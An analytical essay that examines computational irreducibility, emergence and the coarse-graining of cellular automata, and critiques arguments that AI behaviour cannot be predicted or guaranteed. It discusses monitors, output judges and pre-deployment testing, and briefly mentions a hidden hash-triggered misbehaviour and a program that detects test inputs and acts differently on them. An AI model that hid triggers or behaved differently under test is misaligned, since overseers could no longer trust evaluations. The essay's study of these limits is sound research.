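If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and its replies have a maximum length, one could in principle check them all. But even if every atom in the universe tested a million prompts per second, this would take more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁵ years.

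Trying every prompt would take that much computation, but some properties can be proved with much less. If the software around the model removes one token from the list of allowed outputs, we know without testing any of the 10⁴'⁶⁹⁹ prompts that the model will never print that token. Melo and colleagues give the example of a model that rates how likely an image is to show a cat. If its last operation turns any number into one between 0 and 1, every possible rating lies in that range.

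They also mention a method for checking many inputs at once. Many neural networks divide their possible inputs into regions and apply one linear formula throughout each region, so a checker can cover a whole region in one calculation. There may still be too many regions to check. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of one common type of network is NP-complete, like the wedding seating plan, though some networks may still be easy to verify.

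When he discusses chess, Gumbau Mezquita treats the time needed to enumerate every position as a limit on every method. He gives the number of positions as about 10⁴⁴ and concludes that no monitor could get through them before the universe ends. He adds that an efficient method would settle whether P equals PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But that class is about how the resources needed grow as problems get larger, which for chess means larger boards. The ordinary 8 × 8 board is a single case, and no result of this kind shows how much work it needs. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but Jonathan Schaeffer's group needed to examine only about 10¹⁴ of them to prove, in 2007, that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

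The number of prompts is a true lower bound on the number of checks needed by someone who can only submit prompts and read the replies, and must be certain that no reply is bad. As with the till receipt, any prompt the checker skips could be the one that changes the answer. Such an exception could fit in a small model, since storing a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about two kilobytes.

A checker who can read the model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) is not bound by that limit, but may still be unable to find the exception. Suppose a program misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of the prompt equals one particular value. The checker can read this rule in the code, but nobody knows a practical way to find a prompt that triggers it. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so finding such a prompt by random trial would take roughly 10⁷⁷ attempts on average, which is impractical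 but far fewer than 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

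## Exact outcomes and useful predictions

Claims that no shortcut exists are usually about exact answers, such as the value of every cell in a row or a guarantee for every possible prompt. Most people who want a prediction need less. A farmer who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't need to know where each drop will land, so the farmer's question may take little computation to answer even if an exact forecast takes a great deal.

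Some philosophers nevertheless think computational irreducibility marks a real difference between kinds of system. They use it to explain emergence, in which a system develops large-scale features that seem new and unexpected even to someone who knows everything about its parts.

### Features that only a simulation reveals

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defended a modest version of the idea. A feature is weakly emergent if it follows from what the parts do, but one can derive it only by simulating them. (Strong emergence is the more controversial view that the feature, such as conscious experience, is something over and above the parts.)

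Tabatabaei Ghomi explains the difference with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is

x(t) = A cos(ωt),

where A is the size of the swing and ω depends on how fast it swings. Anyone can put in a value of t without following the swings before it. Nobody has such a formula for the ball in a pinball machine, so one has to play the game or simulate it bump by bump.

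In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), Bedau identified weakly emergent systems with Wolfram's irreducible ones, whose behaviour no "essentially simpler" computation can determine. He calls such behaviour unpredictable "in practice in principle", because every predictor, however clever or well equipped, would have to simulate it. He relies on irreducibility to rule out the possibility that someone will one day find a pinball formula, just as the pendulum formula could be found only after trigonometry was developed.

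Irreducibility would explain why phenomena still seem emergent, although in 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim expected this to change as science advanced. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that nobody can yet derive most of biology or economics from physics. If irreducibility is the obstacle, further progress in physics won't remove it.

Philippe Huneman adds a second condition, that there must be stable regularities at the large scale. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, requires the large-scale states to be compressible, so that a short description can replace a long list. The glider in the Game of Life, a small group of cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps, is one such regularity.

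Zwirn (2023) divides emergence into a subjective part, our surprise, and an objective part, the irreducibility of the process. A being who could run thousands of steps in its head might not be surprised. One of his examples is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, changes the square's colour and moves forward. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it repeats a 104-step pattern forever, building a straight track.

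On a grid that starts out all white, the ant is a poor candidate for irreducibility, although Zwirn lists it as one. People had to run a simulation to discover the ant's track, but the track repeats every 104 steps, so once it has begun, anyone can work out where the ant will be after a billion steps by dividing by 104. The simulation also proves that the track continues forever on this grid, because the ant keeps repeating the same moves on untouched squares, although Zwirn describes the track as something nobody can prove. Nobody has proven that the ant builds a track from every starting pattern with finitely many black squares.

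### Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility cannot do the work that Bedau and Huneman need from it.

1. Irreducibility guarantees failure only for a predictor who must be right in every case, or arbitrarily far into the future, or with perfect precision and certainty.
2. Nobody can predict any physical system to that standard. Measurements contain noise, ordinary computers store numbers to between 7 and 16 decimal digits, and many laws hold only with some probability. For instance, carbon dioxide and water form carbonic acid only if the molecules collide at the right angle and with enough energy.
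3. Someone who insists on the perfect standard must therefore call everything in nature emergent, including the pendulum.
4. Someone who accepts a lower standard loses the guarantee. Irreducibility doesn't rule out a "pinball genius" who predicts the ball extremely well without simulating the game.
5. Whether something is emergent then depends on how good a prediction the predictor wants, and the account was supposed to avoid that.

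Step 1 combines three meanings of irreducibility. If irreducibility refers to the halting problem, it only rules out a method that works for every program. If it refers to a growth rate in O-notation, it only rules out a faster method for large inputs. If it means that a problem is NP-hard, like the wedding seating plan, only the exact solution is impractical to find, because programs can quickly find plans that are good enough.

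The restriction to the distant future is the weakest part of the argument, because it comes from O-notation, which drops constant factors. A lower bound can include its constants, and then it also applies to small inputs. For example, adding up 200 prices requires reading all 200 of them.

Bedau's defenders also have a reply to step 3. A real pendulum departs from its formula because of friction, draughts and inexact measurements, none of which makes the calculation longer. A mathematical model has no such noise, so exact prediction is a reasonable standard for it. This standard does separate some models from others, since exact prediction takes little computation for rule 90 but, as far as anyone knows, not for rule 30.

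Tabatabaei Ghomi anticipates something like this and answers that a purely theoretical difference cannot explain what people have noticed about cells and economies. That seems right. Mathematical models may still be irreducible, but the dilemma undermines the inference from irreducibility to the claim that nobody can predict the system well.

According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Bedau has responded to the problem in two ways. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he specified that only an accurate and complete derivation requires simulation, which leads back to step 3. He also suggested that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by the amount of simulation needed, but found that this depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. Zwirn's 2023 defence of irreducibility as the objective part of emergence does not address the dilemma.

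### Prediction comes in degrees

Weather forecasters have long measured the quality of predictions, and one standard measure is the Brier score. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability for rain and one for no rain. Each outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the day's score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. The Brier score is the average over all the days, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

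Tabatabaei Ghomi compares four imaginary forecasters over ten days, all of them rainy.

| Forecaster | Days right | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 | 100% | 2 |

Cautious gets 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 on each of her six good days and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 on each of the four bad ones, which averages 0.48. Bold makes the same predictions but gets a larger penalty for her mistakes.

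We need a baseline to judge these scores. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% every day would score 0.5, so Cautious is barely better than that and Bold is worse. Because it rained on all ten days, someone who always predicted rain would match the Archangel's perfect score, so that score alone doesn't show skill.

### Missing data is a different problem

Weather forecasts are imperfect mainly because the atmosphere is chaotic. If an error in the starting data doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

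Weather services account for incomplete measurements by running an ensemble, which means running the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the measurements. If it rains in 18 of 30 runs, they can forecast a 60% chance of rain. Each run finishes long before the weather it describes, so computing time isn't what prevents a certain forecast. A faster computer could allow more runs or a finer model, but it couldn't supply the missing measurements.

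Rule 30 has the opposite problem, since everyone knows its starting row exactly and the only obstacle is the number of steps.

The pinball machine is an awkward example of irreducibility because a home computer can easily simulate a game faster than the ball moves. The prediction fails because each bump magnifies any tiny error in the measured starting speed, and a formula that needed the starting speed would have the same problem.

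A system that is chaotic at one scale can also be predictable at another. *Prediction* (2010) uses the example of air in an office. Nobody can predict a molecule's path beyond its first few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to predict. Similarly, a chaotic system may settle into one of two regions of behaviour, and a rough description can be enough to predict which one without following the system's path there.

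### Describing an automaton in blocks

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether rough descriptions also help with cellular automata. They started from the observation that physicists rarely want infinite precision. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules, which means describing each automaton by blocks of cells instead of single cells.

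The method replaces every block of N cells with one coarse cell, whose colour depends on what is in the block. The coarse cells must then follow a rule of their own. If P is the conversion from blocks to coarse cells, A is the original rule and B is the coarse one, every starting row must satisfy

P(row after N steps of A) = one step of B on P(row).

Running the original automaton and then blurring the result gives the same pattern as blurring the starting row and then running the coarse automaton. The second way takes less computation because there are fewer cells and fewer steps. The match has to be exact, so approximate rules don't count.

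Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but a coarser description of them follows rule 128, one of the simplest rules. Rule 146 makes a cell black if the three cells above are all black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. The coarser description replaces each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is black only if the whole block is black. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in the row above. After three steps, a block is therefore solid black only if it and both its neighbours were solid black before, which is how rule 128 treats single cells.

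The coarse rule predicts that a solid stretch of 1,001 black cells will lose one cell at each end per step, leaving 801 after 100 steps, whatever surrounds it. On a random starting row, however, there is soon almost nothing left for the rule to predict. Three black cells in a given place after ten steps require 23 black cells at the start, and the chance of that is about one in eight million.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, some of which used more than two colours. They failed with the other 16, which were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. They didn't know whether these rules resist coarse-graining or whether the search had been too small. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that the search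 had been too small.

The number of conversions to try grows very quickly with block size. There are 2ᴺ possible blocks of N cells, and each can become black or white. Leaving out the two conversions that give every block the same colour, there are 65,534 to try for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. At a thousand a second, trying all the conversions for blocks of seven would take about 10²⁸ years.

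That figure is another upper bound from a slow method. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. Their program assigns colours one block at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it breaks the condition. For blocks of four, this took about 80 million comparisons instead of 17 billion. They looked only for coarse versions that are themselves elementary rules, and found none for 20 of the rules, including the original 16. They could not prove that larger blocks would fail too, so whether rule 30 can be coarse-grained remained open.

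### What became of rule 110

Rule 110 matters most here because it can run any program. It is among the 240 successes, and some later summaries treat this as striking. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), coarse-graining turned rule 110 into "a much simpler predictable system", and *Prediction* describes the result in similar terms.

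The simple system is rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. Rule 0 appears because rule 110 never produces the block 01010, where 1 is black. Rule 110 makes a cell 0 only when the three cells above it are 000, 100 or 111, so 010 can only come from 11100 in the row above. To get another 1 after 010, the row above must continue with a 1, giving 111001. The block's fifth cell then lies below 010 or 011, which both give 1, so it cannot be 0.

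Suppose we now colour a coarse cell black if its block is 01010 and white otherwise. The starting row may contain black coarse cells, but every later row is white.

The forecast "no block will be 01010" has a perfect Brier score but is hardly any use, because it rules out only one of the 32 possible blocks and doesn't help choose among the other 31. Israeli and Goldenfeld described this as a predictable aspect of rule 110, "however trivial", and looked for better examples. They also found coarse versions of rule 110 that lose very little, such as one that replaces the 64 possible six-cell blocks with 63 colours. But these versions keep all the long-term behaviour of the original, so they are just as hard to predict.

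Blank results are common. Song and Grochow note that a rule has a blank coarse version whenever some block never occurs, and 32 of the 56 new coarse-grainings they list lead to a single uniform colour. The count of 240 rules is therefore a poor guide to how many automata have useful coarse versions.

A few of the coarse versions keep useful information. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Its coarse version replaces each block of two cells with a single cell, coloured white, grey or black for zero, one or two cars. This version has an exact rule and shows where the jams are. Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied an automaton with 14 colours that can imitate every other automaton. Its published rule left some cases unspecified, and they chose to have cells keep their colour in those cases. The completed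 automaton has a coarse version with four colours that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a coarse version that isn't blank. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves rule 128, which is easy to predict. The example is artificial because the letters and digits never affect each other, but one such case is enough for the dilemma. Tabatabaei Ghomi himself cites the change from rule 110 to rule 0 and concludes that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view, but neither example supports such a general claim.

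### Rough questions that are as hard as exact ones

In a system that can run any program, a single large-scale fact can depend on an entire computation. For example, a starting pattern in the Game of Life can run a chosen program and begin to fire gliders if the program stops. An observer could see whether the population keeps growing without seeing single cells, but predicting that growth means predicting whether the program stops, and ignoring the small details doesn't make this easier. Zwirn notes that even whether a pattern will eventually die out is undecidable.

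Even when the question is limited to a given number of steps, there is no quick general way to predict whether the gliders will appear, because a method that has to work for every program can do little better than running it.

This is the best reply to the claim that rough predictions avoid irreducibility, but it applies only to systems that work this way, whether by design or by chance. A random pattern in the Game of Life usually settles down, and anyone who has watched a few can predict roughly what the next will do.

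For some computations, even a slightly better guess seems to require all the work. Suppose a computer runs a chain of a billion hashes and turns on a lamp if the last hash begins with a binary 1. The outcome is easy to see, but someone who hasn't run the chain can only give a 50% chance that the lamp will light up, for an expected Brier score of 0.5. If the hash function is as good as cryptographers believe, no method that takes much less computation does noticeably better.

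The lamp is therefore an exception to the idea that only perfect predictions take a lot of computation. This depends on assuming that typical cases are hard and that even partial information about the answer is hard to get, which is a stronger assumption than irreducibility.

Even here, the difficulty depends on the question. With 1,000 such lamps, each connected to a computer hashing a different file, anyone can predict with more than 99% confidence that between 450 and 550 will light up. Rule 30 seems to behave the same way. About half of the centre cells computed so far are black, and Wolfram's second prize question is whether the two colours are equally common in the long run. We can make a good guess about how many of the next million centre cells will be black without a shortcut for computing any particular one.

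### Must a prediction copy the process?

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask whether a successful prediction, however long it takes, has to reproduce the process it predicts. They are interested in free will and whether people can be the source of their decisions if the laws of nature determine everything.

Krumm and Müller give the example of a cook called John, who chooses among thousands of possible breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The evening before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain in perfect detail and set a computer, locked in a safe, to simulate them. The simulation may finish half an hour before breakfast or long after it, but in both cases the computer uses only the previous evening's data. If this threatens John's free will, it does so equally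 either way, so Krumm and Müller conclude that the speed of the prediction is irrelevant.

They think it matters more whether the computer had to represent John's memory of his wife. If it could get the answer by completely unrelated means, John might reasonably worry that his thoughts were not the source of his choice. But if every successful simulation had to contain something equivalent to those thoughts, in a sense John was present in the safe too. They call this property computational sourcehood. Irreducibility, by contrast, rules out only faster methods. The preprint *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) also denies that the amount of computation needed to determine an action can make someone its source, since the action is still determined.

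Krumm and Müller conjecture that every universal machine uses some form of step-by-step simulation for "most" of the programs it runs. Textbook universal machines work this way. But Krumm and Müller could not prove the conjecture, and much of their paper is about how to state it. Some programs waste steps that a clever machine could skip, and which programs these are may differ from one universal machine to another.

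Even if the conjecture were proved, it would not cover most predictions that people make about each other, because it is about machines that reproduce the exact output of every program. If John's daughter has noticed that he usually makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary, she could guess right nine times out of ten without simulating his thoughts.

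## How arguments about AI use irreducibility

Most arguments that nobody can foresee what a capable AI will do assume that the only way to predict it is to work through its computation. They assume that outside knowledge, like what John's daughter uses to guess his breakfast without simulating his thoughts, isn't enough.

### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that if the behaviour of an AI or its surroundings is computationally irreducible, nobody can guarantee what will happen, even by writing rules meant to stop the AI from ever doing anything bad. He also expects that an "AI constitution", a set of principles for AIs that run much of the world's business, will have consequences people didn't foresee, including some they dislike, however carefully they draft it.

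People could avoid the problem by building an AI that isn't irreducible, but Wolfram thinks such a system "can't make use of the full power of computation". He doesn't conclude that people should not build the more powerful kind. He compares it to the weather, which people partly predict and otherwise try to withstand. He also notes that nobody can prove that a human leader will never do anything crazy.

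Wolfram extended the argument to software in general in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026). Nobody can be sure what an irreducible program will do in a particular case without running that case. He thinks training a neural network puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" that seem to meet the training goals. Some of that irreducibility may later "spurt out" as unexpected behaviour.

### Reading a network instead of running it

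Some critics argue that irreducibility limits what interpretability researchers can achieve when they try to work out what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Training, like evolution, produces a tangle of interacting parts that nobody designed. Some ecologists believe that ecosystems are irreducible, so that nobody can work out in advance what an invading species will do. The critics say that if large networks resemble ecosystems and brains, the most efficient way to predict what an AI will do in some environment is to run it in exactly that environment. They expect reliable forecasts only from rough models, such as game theory, and only about a few features of the AI's behaviour.

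This argument depends heavily on the analogy. Nobody has proven that an ecosystem or a brain is irreducible. Ecologists also can't measure most of what goes on in a forest, whereas a researcher with access to a network can read every number in it. The critics correctly reply that better data doesn't remove irreducibility, but we don't know how much of the ecologists' difficulty comes from irreducibility and how much from missing data.

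The critics also cite the Human Brain Project, an expensive European attempt to simulate a brain, which fell far short of its aim. But one leading neuroscientist who objected to the project at the time called it premature, which is a judgement about what people knew then.

Interpretability can also be useful without a shortcut. A researcher can run the network and read its intermediate results as it runs. If a warning sign appears halfway through, a monitor can stop the run before the AI acts, even if there was no faster way to reach that point.

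### Could an AI predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from the nature of deliberation instead, in an essay for a contest on AI risk held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They regard predicting an AI as a more basic problem than giving it good goals. People can expect the Go program AlphaGo's next move to help it win without knowing the move, but only if they know that winning is its goal. Training might give an AI a different goal from the intended one, and people already need to predict what the AI will do to find out which goal it has.

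They therefore look for a way to predict whether an AI's actions will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives. They argue that no method could make this prediction with certainty for a highly intelligent system.

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe has to be simpler than the system.
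3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any method that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
4. It could therefore use the safety method to predict with certainty how its own deliberation about harmful actions will end.
5. This contradicts step 1, so no such method exists.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend step 1 as an intuition. They accept that an outside observer might predict from a man's brain whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille, but they expect the prediction to take more computation than the choice.

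But some things about a choice can be predicted even when the choice itself can't. The man may not know which dish he will order, but he can be certain that it will be on the menu. A chess program has to search for its next move, but its code can guarantee in advance that the move will be legal. A safety proof could similarly cover every result the deliberation might reach, and the deliberation would still be needed to pick one. So step 1 may hold for the exact result but fail for the target set. The argument is stronger when harmful options really are open to the system and only its reasoning determines which option it takes.

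Step 2 is also doubtful, because an exact copy of the system would predict it without being simpler. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider checkers more complex than the AI, but worry that such a checker would itself be an intelligent system that needed checking. This is a reasonable worry about a copy too, although a copy on a sealed machine can do much less damage than one connected to the world.

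They concede that the argument doesn't apply to merely probable predictions, since people often predict their own choices with high confidence. To cover these, they turn to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, so anything able to control an AI would be about as complex and as dangerous as the AI.

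The theorem shows only that the response of the simplest of the best possible controllers is determined by the state of the system. Many states can share one response, so a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees doesn't need to represent each molecule of air in the room.

### The common argument, premise by premise

Leaving self-prediction aside, the arguments from irreducibility have roughly this form.

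1. A capable AI system is complex.
2. Complex systems are computationally irreducible.
3. Nobody can find out what an irreducible system does except by running it.
4. So nobody can know how the AI will behave before putting it to use.

If "complex" means having billions of parts, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false. Having many parts or steps doesn't make a process irreducible. For example, counting bacteria one by one took a billion additions, but seven multiplications gave the same count.

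If "complex" means behaving in a complicated way, premise 2 is Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which remains a conjecture. Wolfram made an exception for much of AI in 2023. In most neural networks, he wrote, data "ripples once through the system", and without loops the computation is shallow and can't show irreducibility. ChatGPT has a loop, because it reads back the text it has produced so far. He suspected that this might in principle let it perform any computation, but he thought that in practice almost all of its computation was shallow.

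The exception probably covers less of today's AI. Systems that write out long reasoning before they answer, or work for hours as agents, repeat that loop many more times. This makes irreducibility more plausible for them but doesn't prove it. The formal definition also requires infinitely many answers, so it can't apply to a network with a fixed limit on input length, though it could apply to an agent that may run for any number of steps.

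Premise 3 is roughly true of the complete, exact outcome but false of particular features. Wolfram accepts this, saying that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features one can predict without following the whole process.

Wolfram describes such a pocket in an automaton that should turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. The intermediate pattern looks complicated, and the time it takes to settle seems to vary at random. But its boundary can never move outwards, and it keeps moving inwards through the cells inside, which follow elementary rule 122. The boundary could stop too early only if the pattern inside died out, which can't happen under rule 122. The automaton therefore doubles its input correctly for every n, including values nobody has tested. For a second, similar-looking automaton, Wolfram checked every n up to 100,000 and found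 no errors, but he has no proof.

Wolfram answers that the feature people care about may or may not lie in a pocket of reducibility. This is a much weaker claim than that nobody can guarantee anything, and it leaves out that engineers can choose the design. Melo and colleagues proposed a judge that replaces unacceptable outputs. This works however irreducible the AI is, provided that somebody can write the judge.

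### Running the system before using it

Even if premises 1 to 3 were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an AI system is software that people can run before they use it. Irreducibility rules out only predictions that take substantially less computation than the run itself.

A developer can copy an AI system by copying its files, and the copy does the same computation as the original. Most of the systems to which people compare AI can't be copied this way. For example, there is no second atmosphere in which to try out next week's weather, and no duplicate of a person's brain.

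Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The shop can disconnect the agent from the payment system, give it 10,000 old requests and see what it decides. Each test takes about as much computation as handling a real request, so the shop can easily run all 10,000. If the agent's choices are partly random, the shop can run each request several times to see how much the decisions vary.

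If all 10,000 decisions are acceptable and new requests resemble the old ones, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 decisions in 10,000 will be bad. This inference is statistical, so it works whether or not the agent has a shortcut.

The shop can also use the reply for requests it has never seen. The agent can do all its computing while the payment is on hold, and a person or another program can check the decision before any money moves. Nobody has predicted the decision with less computation than running the agent takes, but the shop still knows the decision before it takes effect.

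### What tests leave out

Wolfram anticipated this reply. People can "try tests, and run examples", he wrote, but they can't predict everything that could happen. He asked what an AI in charge of important decisions would do after an earthquake unlike any before, and answered, "We basically won't know until it happens."

Wolfram's more recent experiments show how a long run of successes can mislead. He looked for small Turing machines that seem to add 1 to any number. One with three states is right for every input from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. One with four states is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Failures can be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of tests is enough for every program.

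Random tests give an estimate of the failure rate, but even a low rate may be too high, and for some tasks one failure would be too many. If the shop's agent handles a million requests a month, 3 bad decisions in 10,000 would still mean 300 a month.

The estimate also depends on future inputs resembling the test inputs. Once an agent has acted, its later inputs depend partly on what it did. Customers learn how to get refunds out of it, websites change, and other companies' agents react. Fully testing a year of this would require copies of the customers too. Running a thousand agents side by side on short tasks doesn't show what happens in the twelfth month of a long one. Wolfram also raises the possibility that a program could detect a pattern in the test inputs and treat those cases differently.

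Most of these difficulties come from missing information and would remain even if the AI were perfectly reducible. For example, we know what a fire sprinkler that opens at 70 degrees would do at any temperature, including temperatures nobody has tested. But we don't know whether it will go off next year, because we don't know whether there will be a fire.

Irreducibility could rule out this second kind of knowledge. If there is no shortcut for predicting the feature we care about, we have to run the system in each new situation, and a successful test proves nothing about the next case. The strongest version of the argument therefore combines the two problems. A widely used AI will meet situations that nobody has tested, and there may be no way to determine some important features of its behaviour in those situations except by running it. If so, nobody can be certain beforehand that it will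 behave well in all of them.

The run-it-first reply doesn't refute this version of the argument, although the argument's claim about "some important features" is unproven. It gives reason to doubt guarantees about an AI's behavior, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often the AI will fail or checking its decisions one at a time.

Whether a better method of prediction is impossible or just unknown hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a system next month. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on those who want to use the system, and an unknown method can't help them meet it. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund research, because interpretability researchers might find a method that is only unknown.

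### Limits on what an AI could foresee

Some people use the same ideas to argue that a superintelligent AI would be less powerful than others fear. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, writes that AIs are no more able than people to "jump ahead" of an irreducible process. If he is right, an AI could not work out the details of a long plan that depended on many such processes.

In the 2023 essay, Wolfram also describes irreducibility as "coming to the rescue" against a single AI that dominates everything else. He says that for any achievement, some possible program does better. For any running time, for instance, there is a Turing machine that runs longer before it stops.

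This offers people little protection. There is no largest possible army either, but one country can still have an army that defeats all the others. A program that would beat the dominant AI may be mathematically possible without anyone having built it. Wolfram himself expects a balance among AIs only as the final outcome and sees some danger before then.

Gwern quotes and answers a similar argument by the technologist Ramez Naam, based on complexity theory. If the work needed to design an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Naam concludes that improvement would slow down instead of running away.

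Gwern objects that the AI could get to 100% of its own level by copying itself. The calculation also holds the amount of computing constant, while a capable AI could acquire more. As Gwern reconstructs it, the broader argument is that most important tasks are intractable, so even the best AI would solve only slightly larger problems than people can, for slightly larger rewards.

Gwern rejects nearly every step of the argument. Many tasks don't need an exact answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI can also change the task, as when a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

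Small advantages also add up. From chess ratings, Gwern calculates that the best program of 2016 would have had about a 94% chance of winning a game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, that becomes about 99.8%. (The calculation ignores draws.)

Most of these replies to arguments about intractable problems also apply to irreducible processes. An AI with more computers can simulate more of such a process, or simulate it sooner, and may need only a rough forecast. But faster computers wouldn't give it the information about the world that it lacks. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are "omnipotent", and that putting a real limit on an AI would take a much more detailed analysis.

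Irreducibility would be a greater obstacle to a safety guarantee than to an AI's plans. An AI needs only one plan that works, so it can avoid plans that depend on something hard to predict, and it can correct its course on the way. Overseers who want a guarantee must cover every situation that arises, including the ones that are hard to predict, so rough forecasts would help them less than they help the AI.

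### How cost gets mistaken for impossibility

These writers know a good deal about computation, and several of them state the necessary qualifications somewhere. When they slip from calling a calculation very long to calling it impossible, they usually do so between one sentence and the next.

One cause of confusion is the word "cannot", which can mean either that a calculation would take too long or that it is impossible. Wolfram writes that with irreducible computation "one isn't going to be immediately able to say what will happen". The word "immediately" makes this a claim about how long prediction takes. A few lines later he drops the time limit and writes that "you can't know for sure what will happen".

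People also treat the lack of a known method as proof that none exists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write of probabilistic predictions with a proven margin of error, "As far as we can see, there are no reliable methods", which is a fair report of what they know. But by the end of the essay, they place the behaviour of systems more intelligent than us behind "an epistemic event horizon". That metaphor implies a permanent limit, because no information can return from behind a black hole's event horizon, whereas researchers may still find a reliable method.

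The same essay wrongly equates the computation one program uses with the computation needed to answer the question. Step 1 rests on the intuition that one must "go through the relevant deliberative steps to know the result", but those steps are only one way of reaching the answer. Someone may spend an hour deciding whether to accept a job while a friend who has heard them discuss it for weeks already knows what they will decide.

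Claims about some programs also become claims about whichever program is under discussion. Wolfram writes that very simple programs "can exhibit computational irreducibility" and, in the same sentence, that they "will inevitably" be able to do things we can't foresee. Later in the essay he finds 17 two-state Turing machines that add 1 to their input, and gives a method for proving that each of them does so for every number. (Arguments from the halting problem often contain the same slip.)

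Finally, people assume that if an exact answer is hard to compute, any useful answer is too. Gwern quotes Naam calling the travelling salesman problem exponential "(at least to find an exact solution)", but Naam ignores that qualification in his conclusion about AI. An AI planning a delivery round could use a route 0.05% longer than the shortest one.

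## What has been measured about predicting AI systems cheaply

Whether anyone can predict an AI system with less computing than it takes to run the system depends on what they want to know. Researchers have measured this separately for the outcome of a training run, the frequency of a rare reply, the average output of a network and the answer to a single question. Some of their methods have been proven to give estimates that are right on average. Others extend a pattern from past data, and that pattern may not hold for the next model.

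### The outcome of training

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts, averaged over many tokens. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted a curve to the small runs and extended it:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

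Here L is the final loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c as C grows. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

Someone who wants only the loss can get a prediction this way with much less computation. Like the temperature of a room, the loss averages over so many details that it can be predictable even if they aren't. But the curve is fitted to past runs, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold at the next size.

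Most people also care more about what a model can do, such as pass an exam or write working code, than about its loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports mixed results in predicting these abilities from small models. On some tasks performance jumps at a certain size, on others it gets worse as models grow, and on a few it falls and then recovers. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

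One reason is that steady progress on single tokens can produce a sudden improvement in whole answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct. A model that gets each token right half the time will give a correct answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 200 questions. At 90% per token the score is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Nobody could have extrapolated those scores from earlier scores of zero. Giving credit for each token helps, but *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that a better metric removes only some of the irregularity.

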